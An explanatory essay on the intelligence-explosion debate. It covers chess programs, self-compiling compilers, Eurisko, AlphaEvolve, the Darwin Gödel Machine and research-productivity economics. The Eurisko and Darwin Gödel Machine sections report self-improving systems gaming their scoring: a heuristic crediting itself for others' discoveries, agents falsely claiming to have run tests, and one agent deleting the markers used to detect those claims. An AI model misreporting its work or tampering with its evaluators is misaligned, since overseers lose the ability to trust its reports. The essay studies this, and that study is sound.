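Yudkowsky used Kasparov's 1999 win against the World as an example of how poorly human minds combine, although Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into a game. About 5,000 people voted on a typical move. If they had combined as well as computing power does in a chess program, they would have gained about 900 Elo points over a single voter. If a typical voter was rated 1,600, a respectable club rating, the team would have played at about 2,500, and Kasparov, rated 2,851, would still have been the clear favourite. The World also had four young chess stars to guide it, so it did not depend on its typical voters. Still, the result is poor evidence that people combine any worse than processors do, because adding processors also brings small returns.

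Yudkowsky thought AIs would do better because they could copy the skill of their best member. By the same arithmetic, 5,000 copies of Kasparov who pooled their analysis perfectly would have reached a rating of about 3,750. The rating list that Hippke consulted in 2021 rated Stockfish 14 at 3,745 on one desktop processor. The two scales don't match exactly, so the agreement is partly luck. But the comparison supports Yudkowsky's view that better-designed minds rank above more minds, at least in a game where a better method can replace an enormous amount of search.

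### From chess to research

A reader of Christiano's question argued that chess would be weak evidence about AI as a whole. Chess has a long, consistent record, the reader said, because its progress was slow and steady, built from many small tricks. The reader added that in other problems a single paper has cut the computing needed by twenty orders of magnitude, and that in some, software has barely improved for decades.

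The ratings fit Hanson's view that progress comes from many small insights. AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in the best rating on the Swedish list between 1984 and 2018, and measured each one in years of ordinary progress. The largest equalled four years and came in 2008, when Rybka and the new hardware arrived together. But the list covers programs run on ordinary computers, so it would not have recorded a leap made on special hardware.

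Neural networks complicate the record further. Another reader doubted that Christiano's experiment would help to forecast the effects of AI unless it covered them. The reader's example was KataGo, a Go program that can play at the level of a strong amateur on a single processor core without searching ahead. Older programs could not match this even on large clusters, but KataGo's developers had already used a lot of computing to train it. In a comparison that counts only the computing used during play, the whole gain would appear to come from software. Hippke found that the neural chess program Leela gained from extra computing in much the same way as older programs, but did worse with very little. Christiano replied that progress in other software is still some evidence about neural networks, and that if doubling the research doubled performance in a few different fields, he would expect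 something similar for them. This is reasonable, but he would need evidence from other fields besides chess.

Chess also limits how much a program can gain from better play. Perfect play by both sides probably leads to a draw, so two very strong programs draw most of their games, and extra computing can hardly raise the score. Part of the fall from 70 points per doubling to 30 may therefore reflect this limit rather than a growing difficulty of thinking. Research has no such limit, or at least none that anyone has come near.

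The closest thing to reinvestment in chess was AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017. It learned by playing itself, so each version produced the games that the next one learned from, but the learning method DeepMind had written did not change. It overtook Stockfish after about four hours of training and improved little in the remaining five.

No chess program of this period worked on its own successor. People wrote Rybka and Stockfish, and an extra 500 Elo points did not make either program better at writing chess software.

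## Why compilers and Eurisko did not keep improving themselves

Compilers, unlike chess programs, do work on their own code. A compiler translates the code people write into instructions a processor can carry out, and an optimizing compiler also tries to make those instructions run faster. If a loop repeats the same calculation a million times, for example, the compiler can have the processor do it once and store the answer. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so they can run it on itself. If this makes the compiler faster, it seems that a second run might make it faster still.

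### Running a compiler on itself

Suppose a new optimizing compiler makes programs run 20% faster. Its developers first translate it with an old compiler that does no optimizing, which gives them a slow but working copy. They then use the slow copy to translate the new compiler's source code, and the resulting copy runs 20% faster. If they translate the source code once more with this faster copy, they get a file identical to it. Both copies follow the same rules, so they produce the same instructions, and the faster copy only finishes sooner.

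The standard build of GCC, a widely used free compiler, compiles GCC three times. An existing compiler builds the first version, the first builds the second, and the second builds the third. The build then checks that the second and third versions are identical. If they differ, GCC's developers look for a bug.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Recursion, Magic*, explained that the changes a compiler makes to itself do not make it better at changing itself. He allowed for one exception, in which a compiler has more possible optimizations than it has time to try, so a faster copy would get through more of them. If the first pass makes the compiler 20% faster and the speed-up is proportional to the amount of searching, the second pass makes it 24% faster than the original and the third 24.8%, and further passes never take it beyond 25%. Each pass adds a fifth of what the previous one added, so k is 0.2.

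Yudkowsky called the proportional assumption unrealistic. If it were true, a compiler that doubled the speed of programs would never stop improving, because each pass would add as much as the last. Good compilers often more than double the speed of unoptimized code, but none keeps improving in this way. A compiler can apply only the transformations its programmers have given it, and extra time helps little once it has applied them. One reader of Yudkowsky's post mentioned compilers that record how a program behaves when it runs and use the record to optimize it further, and described the gains as worthwhile but modest.

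### Proebsting's Law

Programmers can give a compiler new transformations, but this has been slow work. In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting proposed, as a counterpart to Moore's Law, that advances in compilers double the speed of typical programs every 18 years. He reasoned that a compiler's optimizations make programs run about four times as fast. If researchers had needed about 36 years to achieve this, they had doubled the speed every 18 years, a gain of about 4% a year. Chips that double in power every 18 months improve about 4,000-fold in 18 years.

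Kevin Scott's *On Proebsting's Law* carried out an experiment that Proebsting had suggested to check his estimate. Computational Complexity's *Moore's Law of Code Optimization* (2015) accepts that there is evidence for the law, but notes that some optimizations eventually move into the hardware, where they count as progress in chips. A 2022 blog post, also titled *On Proebsting's Law*, compared two versions of the LLVM compiler released about ten years apart. Code produced by the newer version ran roughly 10–20% faster, while the law predicts almost 50%, and took about twice as long to compile. Better optimization had therefore slowed the compiler itself, which is the opposite of what a self-improving compiler would need.

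This is good evidence about compilers but weaker evidence about software in general. A compiler must not change what a program does, and it can rarely analyze a program well enough to replace its method with a better one. By contrast, most of the improvement in chess software came from better methods. Proebsting concluded that researchers might do more good by making programmers more productive.

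### A program that rewrote its own rules

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat tried to build a program that could improve its own methods. His program AM, which he wrote at Stanford in the 1970s, started from basic ideas in set theory and used several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, to look for interesting new ideas. It rediscovered prime numbers, among other things. But it stalled, apparently because its heuristics suited the ideas it had started with and it could not invent new heuristics for the fields it had reached. Lenat designed his next program, Eurisko, to discover heuristics as well.

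Inventing heuristics turned out to be much harder than inventing mathematics. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), traced the difference to the programming language, Lisp. AM stored each mathematical idea as a short Lisp program, and a small change to such a program often gives another sensible idea. For example, using the same number for both inputs of multiplication gives squaring. A heuristic required a long piece of Lisp code, and a small change nearly always made it useless or harmful.

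Lenat therefore designed a new language for Eurisko. It divided each heuristic into dozens of labelled parts, such as when to use it and what to do, so changing one part usually produced another meaningful heuristic. Eurisko could then apply heuristics to other heuristics, including those for changing heuristics. For instance, it turned the advice to investigate extreme cases into advice to investigate cases close to the extremes. By Yudkowsky's account, Lenat spent most of his conceptual effort on this language. This means a person, not the program, solved the hardest part of the problem.

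Eurisko became famous for winning a 1981 national contest in Traveller, a science-fiction role-playing game, in which players designed a fleet of warships within a fixed budget. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* (1984) describes how the program designed ships, simulated a battle, analysed the result, adjusted the fleets and tried again. Lenat left it running each night. LessWrong's article on Eurisko explains that in the morning he reviewed its work and sometimes removed errors and unpromising heuristics by hand. The program entered the contest with nearly a hundred ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, and had never played against a person before.

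The organisers changed the rules a week before the 1982 contest. Eurisko used the heuristics it had found earlier to design another fleet, and won again. Its tactics included destroying its own damaged ships so they would not slow down the rest. The organisers then told Lenat they would cancel the contest if he entered again, and he agreed to stay out.

In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the 1981 win and the program about 40%, and added that neither could have won alone. This was his own impression, since nobody else had watched the program work. It is also unclear how much of Eurisko's 40% came from changing its own heuristics. A program with fixed heuristics that simulated thousands of battles might have found much the same fleet. The second win is better evidence that the program had learned something reusable, because Eurisko had only a week to adapt.

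### Cheating heuristics and the recovered code

Eurisko scored each heuristic's worth and raised the score when the heuristic helped to discover something valuable. One of its first new heuristics soon had almost the highest possible score. Lenat eventually realised that it was adding its own name to the list of discoverers after other heuristics made valuable discoveries. Another new heuristic marked all the heuristics the program had invented as bad and due for deletion. By chance, that heuristic was among the first Eurisko deleted, which solved the problem. Lenat responded by adding a small core of code that the program could not change.

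A system that can change everything about itself can also change how it judges whether a change is good. Lenat prevented Eurisko from changing part of that judgment, and he supplied some of it himself each morning. Both may have been necessary, but they meant that some of Eurisko's most important parts could improve only when he improved them.

Eurisko also needed many new concepts and starting heuristics for every subject it worked on. According to LessWrong, this is why Lenat began Cyc, which he first intended to supply Eurisko with the everyday knowledge it lacked.

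For forty years hardly anyone could check these stories, because Lenat had kept Eurisko's source code private and later said he had no copy. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* reports that programmers found the code in November 2023, in an archive of old Stanford files that had been password-protected until Lenat died that August. Another programmer then got Eurisko running on a modern version of its old Lisp system "with almost no changes". Traveller players celebrated the recovery in a discussion titled *Eurisko Lives*.

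The recovered code is good evidence that Eurisko was a working program, which some people had doubted because the published papers left out so much technical detail. It doesn't show how well the program improved itself. To find out, someone would have to repeat the Traveller runs without Lenat's help, once with Eurisko free to change its heuristics and once with its original heuristics held fixed.

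### Why the improvements ran out

Yudkowsky's explanation for the compiler is that the part doing the improving never gets better at improving. This doesn't quite fit Eurisko, which could change the heuristics that changed its heuristics. Yudkowsky considered it in one sense more recursive than either humans or natural selection. He thought it stalled because it lacked "insight", the abstract knowledge that lets a person ignore most of the possible changes and go straight to a promising one. Eurisko made its changes blindly or by following simple rules, so each improvement led to too few others.

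In the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), he compared Eurisko to a bond that pays little interest. The comparison is slightly misleading, because even a bond that pays 1% a year grows exponentially if the interest is reinvested, whereas Eurisko stopped improving. A k below 1 describes Eurisko better.

He also generalized the reasoning behind the folded-in Moore's Law there. Suppose that steady outside work gives a system ability F(t) after time t. If the system does the work itself, its ability y changes at rate F(y). With high returns its growth accelerates, but with low returns it can grow more slowly alone than with outside help. Yudkowsky wrote that a system whose output is flat or bounded could be stuck for a billion years, and that this was why compilers don't take off. Hanson replied that it was an open question which AIs would gain the extra growth. The equation doesn't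 settle this, because people disagree about F.

By 2013 Yudkowsky emphasized how capable the system is, remarking that mice would do little better than chance at modifying mice. This explains Eurisko better than the compiler argument does, and it implies a different remedy. If the trouble is that some part of the system stays fixed, engineers should let the system change that part, but if the system is not clever enough, letting it change more of itself won't help much and may only give it more ways to cheat.

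Lenat thought Eurisko stopped improving because it had too little knowledge, and Hanson found this plausible. Yudkowsky thought Lenat was wasting his life on Cyc. He argued that a large store of hand-written facts, without the hidden processes that let a brain use what it knows, was like a tape recorder playing back human words. The success of language models suggests that both sides were partly right, since these models contain an enormous amount of knowledge that nobody entered by hand.

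### Whether self-improvement is ordinary

Hanson saw nothing unusual in tools that improve tools. In his debate with Yudkowsky, he imagined a company called UberTool that hoped for a burst of such improvement, which he called a storm of mutual improvement. He thought such storms usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in history had been large and long enough to change the growth rate of the world economy. He asked why Yudkowsky reserved the word "recursive" for changes to the design of a mind, when many inventions make further inventions easier. On this view, the gains from compilers and Eurisko ran out because gains from tools that improve tools usually run out.

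Yudkowsky answered that inventing farming and rewriting one's own source code are different events, and that people should at least distinguish them before arguing about whether their effects are similar. He used the word processor to explain why ordinary tools have small effects. If Engelbart expected cutting and pasting to make writing 20% more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of a writer's effort goes into struggling with the typewriter, the real gain would be only 2%. The rest of the effort goes into thinking of good sentences and arguments, which the software can't help with. Yudkowsky argued that an AI rewriting its own thinking would be working on the part that ordinary tools don't improve.

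Yudkowsky used Intel as an example of weak feedback, guessing that the company would hardly slow down if its engineers had to use ten-year-old computers. A commenter named Jed, who had worked there, replied that chip design time depended closely on computing power. He estimated that with computers from ten years in the future, a design cycle might run hundreds of times faster, although many physical manufacturing experiments would not. In practice, design cycles had stayed about the same length because the chips had become hundreds of times more complex. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not known how heavily Intel relied on simulating the physics of its chips.

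This exchange supports Hanson. Chips do help to design better chips, and for decades the result was steady exponential growth rather than an explosion. But the human designers did not get faster, so replacing them might still change the result. Neither Eurisko nor Intel is a test of this, because Eurisko was too weak to replace a researcher and Intel's computers only assisted its engineers.

### AlphaEvolve

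Language models make it possible to build a system like Eurisko that is much better at choosing changes. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, keeps a collection of programs for some task and gives promising ones to Gemini, Google's language model, which proposes changes. An automatic test scores each new program, and the best ones become the starting points for further changes. Because Gemini was trained on a great deal of code, it can propose changes that are likely to make sense, whereas Eurisko's mutations were mostly blind.

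AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires. It also made an important calculation in the software that trains Gemini 23% faster, which cut total training time by about 1%. AlphaEvolve took days to do work that would normally have taken engineers months.

Google can use a cheaper training process to train a better Gemini, and then use the better Gemini in AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve's improvements to training can therefore improve AlphaEvolve itself, but only through Google's engineers and a training run. In its report, DeepMind described the gains as moderate and said that each round of feedback took months. During an AlphaEvolve run, Gemini, the procedure for choosing programs and the tests that people had written all stayed fixed.

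On Yudkowsky's compiler assumption, a 1% gain that feeds back on itself levels off at about 1.01%. Even if AlphaEvolve found a new 1% saving every six months, halving the cost of training would take about 35 years. The published results cover only one round of gains, so they can't show whether later rounds would be smaller. But they do show that the comparison with mice no longer holds, because a system that finds improvements expert engineers had missed is doing far better than chance.

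### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine is closer to Eurisko because it edits its own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. They started with a simple coding agent, a language model with tools for editing files and running commands. The agent looked at problems it had failed to solve and changed its own code to do better. If the changed agent still worked, it joined an archive of agents that could be modified next.

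After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of real software problems from the SWE-bench test, up from 20% at the start. On another coding test, the score rose from 14% to 31%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and learned to produce several solutions and choose among them. When the original agent made all the changes instead, scores also rose, but by less, so improving the improver helped.

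The Darwin Gödel Machine's language model stayed fixed throughout. Eighty rounds are too few to establish whether the gains would have levelled off, but better tools can add only so much to what a given model can do. The month the paper appeared, Anthropic reported that its new model Claude Opus 4 solved about 72% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified with two simple tools. The comparison is rough because the sets of problems differed and models may have seen some of them in training. Still, switching to a newer model seems to have helped more than 80 rounds of work on the tools around the old one.

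The system also cheated much as Eurisko had. Some agents falsely claimed to have run tests. When the researchers asked the system to reduce these claims, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect them. Language models are far better than Eurisko at proposing changes, but a self-improving system still needs a judge that it can't alter.

Hyperagents, a 2026 successor by some of the same researchers, lets the agent also rewrite the procedure that generates its changes. This removes one of the fixed parts, but the underlying language model still stays the same throughout.

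### Making training code faster

Anthropic has given successive models the same task: make a program that trains a small language model run as fast as possible. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Anthropic's best model achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025 and about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

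Here the model improved while the task and the starting program stayed the same. The gains have not levelled off so far, and a seventeenfold rise in eleven months is far faster than anything in the history of compilers. But this was not a system improving itself. People at Anthropic built each new model, with more computing power and growing help from previous models, and the program that the models sped up was not the one that trained the next model.

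A 52-fold speed-up also depends on how slow the program was to begin with. AlphaEvolve cut only 1% from the training time of Gemini, whose code many expert engineers had already worked on. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reported a result between these two. He let an agent spend about two days editing the training program of his own small language model, which he had already tuned by hand. The agent tried about 700 changes, and around 20 of them together cut the training time by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The agent did not change itself. Compilers show the same pattern, since switching on the optimizer can make a program several times faster, while further research on the optimizer adds a few per cent a year.

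Anthropic's figures are therefore strong evidence that AI systems have become much better at the kind of work that improves AI, but weaker evidence about how much AI research will speed up, because a company's own training code has far less waste to remove. An AI could still gain more by finding a better way to train models than by making the current way run faster, just as chess programs gained more from new methods than they could have from any compiler. But a faster program can be tested within minutes, while testing a new training method can take weeks on thousands of chips.

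## Moore's Law and the rising cost of new ideas

Chip makers have spent far more on research than chess or compiler programmers did, and their accounts record roughly how much, so the returns on their work are easier to estimate. In 2013 Yudkowsky cited Intel as a case of high returns. The company had put exponentially more money and researchers' time into each generation of processors, but the processors' power had also grown exponentially, with a shorter doubling time.

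Science as a whole looked much worse to him, since the world's output of scientific papers was doubling about every 27 years without a matching rise in visible progress. He mostly blamed human institutions, but allowed that discoveries might be getting harder to make about as fast as new researchers joined. He did not want to model AI on either record, because he did not expect one law of growth to cover every case.

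### Kurzweil's answer

When Yudkowsky asked Kurzweil in 2001 why his chart did not show Moore's Law speeding up once computers surpassed the brain, Kurzweil first answered that superintelligent machines were what would keep the trend going. He took the trend as given. One defense of this view is that the trend has survived many changes of hardware, while nobody has any experience of superintelligence.

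Yudkowsky expected faster engineers to beat the old trend, but admitted that it is difficult to observe directly how fast chips get harder to improve. Intel may have spent more on research whenever the problems got harder, to meet the industry's expectations. He also thought it unfair to hold Kurzweil to an improvised answer, and understood that Kurzweil had since changed his view.

Kurzweil's chart corresponds to setting λ to zero in Jones's equation for research, meaning that extra effort doesn't speed up progress at all. If Intel was following a timetable, its progress would have looked equally steady whether or not more researchers could have made it faster.

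Yudkowsky's argument also treats the engineers as constant, which Tim Tyler criticized in *Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Tyler expected machines to take over more of the work gradually, and called it "hopelessly crude" to imagine a period of human progress followed by one of machine progress. If he is right, the effective work behind each generation of chips grew faster than the number of engineers. Judging how much this matters requires an estimate of the effort.

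### Eighteen times as many researchers

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured research productivity in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They divided research spending by the wages of skilled workers to get an "effective" number of researchers, then divided a technology's growth rate by that number. If a fixed number of researchers can sustain exponential growth, research productivity stays constant.

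From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip grew at a steady 35% a year, compounded continuously, doubling about every two years. The effective number of researchers rose more than 18-fold over the same period, so research productivity fell to about an eighteenth of its starting value.

Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity had fallen in other fields too. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat kept rising, but the research effort behind them grew much faster. In medicine, they counted the years of life gained from lower death rates, and found that research productivity for heart disease and several cancers had fallen by factors of 1.2 to 25.3. It had also fallen across a sample of companies, and for the US economy as a whole it had fallen 41-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s. They concluded that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years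 to keep its economy growing at the same rate.

### Why returns on chips did not fade

These declines are evidence that a fixed number of people can't sustain exponential growth. In an intelligence explosion, though, research input grows with output, and the outcome depends on r, the number of times output doubles each time research input doubles. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research input doubled about 4.2 times, so r was about 5. Each doubling of transistor counts took only about 15% more research than the one before.

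In Yudkowsky's series of doublings, the researchers run on the chips they design, and he assumed that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each doubling instead takes 15% more work than the last, the doublings take 18 months, 10.3 months, 5.9 months and so on. The total time rises from 36 months to about 42, so the added difficulty hardly changes the result.

The 18-fold figure also implies that human engineers' effort grew by about 7% a year, the growth rate missing from his argument about them. If r were below 1, transistor counts would have grown by less than 7% a year in the long run, but they grew by 35%.

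The exact value of r depends on what counts as research input:

| Research input | Growth, 1971–2014 | r |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor research only | 8-fold | 7.0 |
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 5.0 |
| Estimate in a 2017 draft of the study | 78-fold | 3.3 |
| Cumulative effort, with little work before 1971 | 52-fold | 3.7 |

Strictly, r refers to cumulative effort, not effort per year. If effort had already been growing by 7% a year for a long time before 1971, cumulative effort would also have grown 18-fold and r would still be 5. But the industry was young in 1971, so the last row assumes that all earlier work amounted to five years' worth at the 1971 rate.

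The main estimate also leaves out research in other fields that chip makers drew on, such as optics and chemistry. If counting this research and Tyler's better tools raised the growth in effort to 1,000-fold, r would still be about 2. Effort would have to have grown about two-million-fold for r to be 1. Yudkowsky's report credits Carl Shulman with a similar observation, that Intel does not employ 343 million people.

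### Factories and crowded laboratories

A high r doesn't guarantee a fast intelligence explosion, because chip factories take years to build and each chip takes weeks or months to make. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort grew slowly enough for new factories to keep up. If machine researchers doubled their effort every few months, they would spend much of their time waiting for factories and chips.

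A low λ can represent such delays, because it means that extra effort brings little extra speed. If λ is 0.2 and r is still 5, each doubling in the folded-in Moore's Law would take about 90% as long as the last, and the series would take about 14 years instead of 42 months. The historical record fits both cases equally well, because when effort grows steadily, the steady rate of progress depends only on the ratio of λ to β. An AI that improved its software first would avoid the wait for factories, but its progress would depend on r for AI software, which may differ from r for chips.

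According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Ekerdt and Wu attribute about half of the apparent crowding in research to falling average ability among researchers, since the most able people tend to go into research first. Additional copies of an AI would be as able as the original, so λ might be higher for them than for people.

### The economy as a whole

*Estimating Idea Production* notes that Bloom and colleagues' figures for the whole US economy imply an r of only about 0.32. At that value, doubling research effort raises productivity by about 25%, and doubling productivity takes nearly nine times the effort. Productivity here means total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. If an economy could reinvest only its gains in TFP, growth would slow.

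An automated economy could reinvest more than that. If machines did all the work, including building more machines, output would double whenever the number of machines doubled, and any gain in productivity would shorten the doubling time. Growth could therefore accelerate even with an r of 0.32. But this would be the economic speed-up that Hanson modelled, not a software explosion on existing chips, and it would need factories and raw materials.

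The estimate of 0.32 is also fragile. *Estimating Idea Production* points out that it assumes a λ of 1, or at least well above zero, and that neither the study by Bloom and colleagues nor its data support this. Steady growth despite rising effort could mean that ideas are harder to find, or that extra spending on research never had much effect on productivity. This objection is less persuasive for chips, because it is hard to believe that the industry could have made the same progress without expanding its research, but it still leaves λ uncertain.

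The gap between 5 and 0.32 probably also reflects what each number measures. Transistor density is one engineering target, while TFP depends on everything people produce. Most of that production benefits only indirectly from denser chips. Doubling the transistors in a computer rarely doubles the research someone can do with it. If research output rises by only 20% when density doubles, then 15% more work per doubling nearly cancels the gain.

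### Whether ideas really got harder to find

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, objected that whether research productivity fell depends on what counts as an idea. The yearly increase in transistors per chip was about 1.16 million times as large in 2014 as in 1971. Research productivity fell 18-fold if each idea adds a fixed percentage to the total, but rose about 64,000-fold if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* had made a similar point about an early draft of Bloom et al., which put the rise in researchers at 25-fold. It argued that nobody should be surprised if it takes 25 times as many researchers to double a density that is already 32 million times as high.

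Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that ideas have no natural unit, and write that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper. This problem does not affect r, which compares doublings of transistor density with doublings of research effort and so does not require a definition of an idea.

Guzey and colleagues also tried to show how easily the 18-fold figure could shrink. Counting only semiconductor research reduces it to 8. If half of that research had nothing to do with denser chips, the figure falls to 4. If the average researcher now produces a quarter as many ideas because the most talented have moved to software, it falls to 1, and if large old companies waste half of their researchers' effort, it falls to a half. Guzey and colleagues presented this as an exercise and thought it extremely unlikely that the true effort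 had stayed constant. Bloom and colleagues replied by asking whether anyone believed that as many researchers of equal quality worked on Moore's Law in 1975 as in 2005. Their reply is convincing, but it matters more for an intelligence explosion that each of these corrections would make r higher than 5.

Dividing research spending by wages is supposed to adjust for talent, since better researchers earn more. But pay varies much less than ability. In 1976 Steve Wozniak earned $25,000 a year at Hewlett-Packard, about 1.2 times the average salary of a male graduate, although he could already design computers with half as many chips as the ones on sale. The choice of companies is questionable too. The blog Nintil asked whether Broadcom or Analog Devices, whose research counts towards the total, had ever contributed a chip to the Moore's Law chart.

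The economy-wide result has a more serious weakness, because TFP is a poor measure of innovation. US TFP fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose by 16% and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970, even though income per person had doubled. If TFP misses much of what research achieves, r for the economy is higher than 0.32, but nobody knows by how much. Guzey and colleagues noticed that US TFP had grown linearly since 1950. Bloom and colleagues replied that if exponential growth in research brings only linear growth in productivity, exponential growth must be getting even harder to achieve.

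Recent studies of individual firms suggest that ideas are not getting harder to find. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The rising returns to R&D*, examined US manufacturers from 1976 to 2018 and found that the returns on a firm's own research had risen sharply. Rivals' research had also become more effective, so each innovation became obsolete sooner and added less to the firm's growth. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, found that firms get more patents from a given amount of research than they used to, and that the link between patents and productivity growth is about as strong as before. The growth that patents don't account for had weakened. An essay in Asterisk likewise suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell rather than harder to find. Patents are an unreliable measure of ideas, however, since firms can file more of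 them without having better ideas.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists at least five ways to measure research productivity and notes that they do not move together. The Progress Forum post *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* accepts that ideas get harder to find but argues that people also get better at finding them. It argues that growth depends on the balance between the two and has usually accelerated over the long run.

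The firm-level findings matter for AI because they concern what happens after a discovery. If ideas are still plentiful but rivals and reluctant customers leave firms with less of the benefit, the economy's low r partly reflects market conditions. A company that uses AI to improve its own AI can benefit from a discovery without first selling it, but it still has to test the discovery and pay for the computing.

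## The research programme of 2013 and what became of it

An estimate such as r for chips compares the work people put into a technology with the progress that resulted. Yudkowsky ended his 2013 report by asking for more research of this kind. He proposed that researchers write each position on the intelligence explosion as a set of growth curves, identify which curves past observations rule out, and calculate what the remaining curves predict.

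He wanted equations mainly because they expose assumptions. People arguing in ordinary words can disagree about what a theory predicts as well as whether it is true. Once a theory is written as an equation, anyone can calculate its predictions. He did not expect this to end the dispute, since economists have many formal models of whole economies and still disagree about which are roughly right.

### Three steps

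In the first step, a researcher would write one person's position, such as Hanson's, as curves relating cumulative investment to output. The researcher would also record which curves that person thinks history has ruled out and any assumptions about how the curves fit together, for example that one always lies below another.

Yudkowsky wanted researchers to test their own equations with awkward questions. If linear gains in intelligence always take exponentially larger brains, why are human brains only four times the size of chimpanzee brains? Suppose that intelligence rises by the same amount each time a brain quadruples in size. This logarithmic curve fits humans and chimpanzees, but it also implies that another fourfold increase would produce a mind as far above ours as ours is above a chimpanzee's. Few people who expect an intelligence explosion to fizzle out would accept that. They could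 reply that humans owe most of their advantage to culture, but then they would have to say how much.

In the second step, researchers would combine several people's positions into one model. They would also draw up a large table showing which assumptions lead to which outcomes, and which observations are hard to reconcile with each assumption. Yudkowsky did not want them to judge between the positions yet.

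The third step was to work out what a reasonable person should believe. Researchers would start with a range of curves wide enough to include something close to the truth, giving more weight to simpler ones. They would reduce the weight of curves that fit history badly and sample the rest to get a probability for each outcome. They would also vary the model, or leave out part of it, to see how much the answers changed.

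Yudkowsky warned against finding the one curve that best fits the past, because nobody knows, for example, exactly how hard it was to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*. But he also did not want the model to be too vague. Moore's Law has been very steady, so a method that can't produce a narrow forecast for it must have started with too much uncertainty.

Yudkowsky thought that even a successful third step would give only a few crude yes-or-no answers. He expected "AI go FOOM" to be one of them, because he believed history rules out most regular curves that don't lead to an explosion, but he didn't claim to know how fast an explosion would be.

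The chip record shows how difficult this kind of elimination is, since it fits a high λ and a low one equally well. When past data can't distinguish two curves, the answer depends on how much weight the researchers gave each one at the start, which is what people were arguing about.

### Questions with and without answers

Yudkowsky separated the questions he most wanted answered from those that research could probably answer. Everyone at MIRI wanted to know when an intelligence explosion was likely, but he thought a model would only confirm that nobody knew. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated in 1988 that a computer doing a hundred trillion operations a second would match the human brain. Such computers arrived in 2008, earlier than Moravec had predicted, but human-level AI did not come with them. Yudkowsky's median date was 45 years earlier than Carl Shulman's, and they were still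 trying to work out why.

| Question | What Yudkowsky expected from research |
|---|---|
| Could an AI less capable than a human start an explosion? | He could not see how to find out, but saw no strong reason why it must stay unknown |
| How fast would an AI be improving around the human level? | A reasonable chance of useful evidence |
| Would early growth be smooth or jerky? | A reasonable chance of useful evidence |
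| Is human intelligence the limit, does Good's argument hold, and would one project or the whole economy carry the explosion? | He had opinions already, but a formal argument might persuade outsiders or reveal a weakness |
| How long until a successful AI project, how much are smarter researchers worth compared with a thousand times the computing power, and what is the best warning sign? | Strong evidence was unlikely |

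He was probably too pessimistic about comparing researchers with computing power. AI companies now spend enormous sums on both, so economists can try to estimate how well one replaces the other.

One of Yudkowsky's arguments for high returns did not fit the programme, because evidence could not affect it. A mind smarter than ours would look for unusually good investments that nobody has thought of, and it could ignore the bad ones. Yudkowsky inferred that our ignorance should raise our estimate of its returns. He admitted that this argument seemed impossible to defeat, and he did not know how people in a world without such hidden opportunities could ever discover that there were none. He therefore gave it little weight in his case, which is reasonable, since the same argument could support almost any forecast about a superintelligence.

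### The terms for funding

Yudkowsky thought the whole project would either be about the size of a PhD thesis or need several researchers and serious funding. Someone could do parts of the first step on a smaller scale. MIRI would fund the work only if it saw a high enough chance of real new answers for the money.

Applicants needed some mathematical economics, or at least the ability to set up and solve differential equations. They also had to know how a model with many parameters can fit past data well and still predict badly, write well enough for publication, and guard against bias, including the wish to reach a neutral or uncertain conclusion. They did not need to know the literature on the intelligence explosion, which Yudkowsky thought they could learn by reading the few earlier debates and talking to the people involved.

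MIRI had little reason to pay for the work. Yudkowsky reasoned that research is valuable to someone only if it might change what they do, and he already believed in the intelligence explosion. A model that agreed with him would change none of his plans, and he did not expect one that disagreed, though it would change them drastically. He admitted that he would probably expect to find a mistake in such a model, but said he would try to examine the parts he liked just as hard. The work would therefore have mainly benefited people outside MIRI who were still undecided, and he offered them a mailing list and the possibility of a grant with demanding conditions.

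### How readers received it

MIRI (2013) released the report on 29 April and presented it as explaining one of the open problems in its research programme. Yudkowsky announced it on LessWrong in *New report*, where he said he had first planned it as a series of posts on open problems in "Friendly AI", his term for AI with good goals. He invited people to join a private mailing list that he intended to keep small and technical. Elsewhere, a MIRI writer said the organisation's online writing also aimed to "lure young economists" into the problem.

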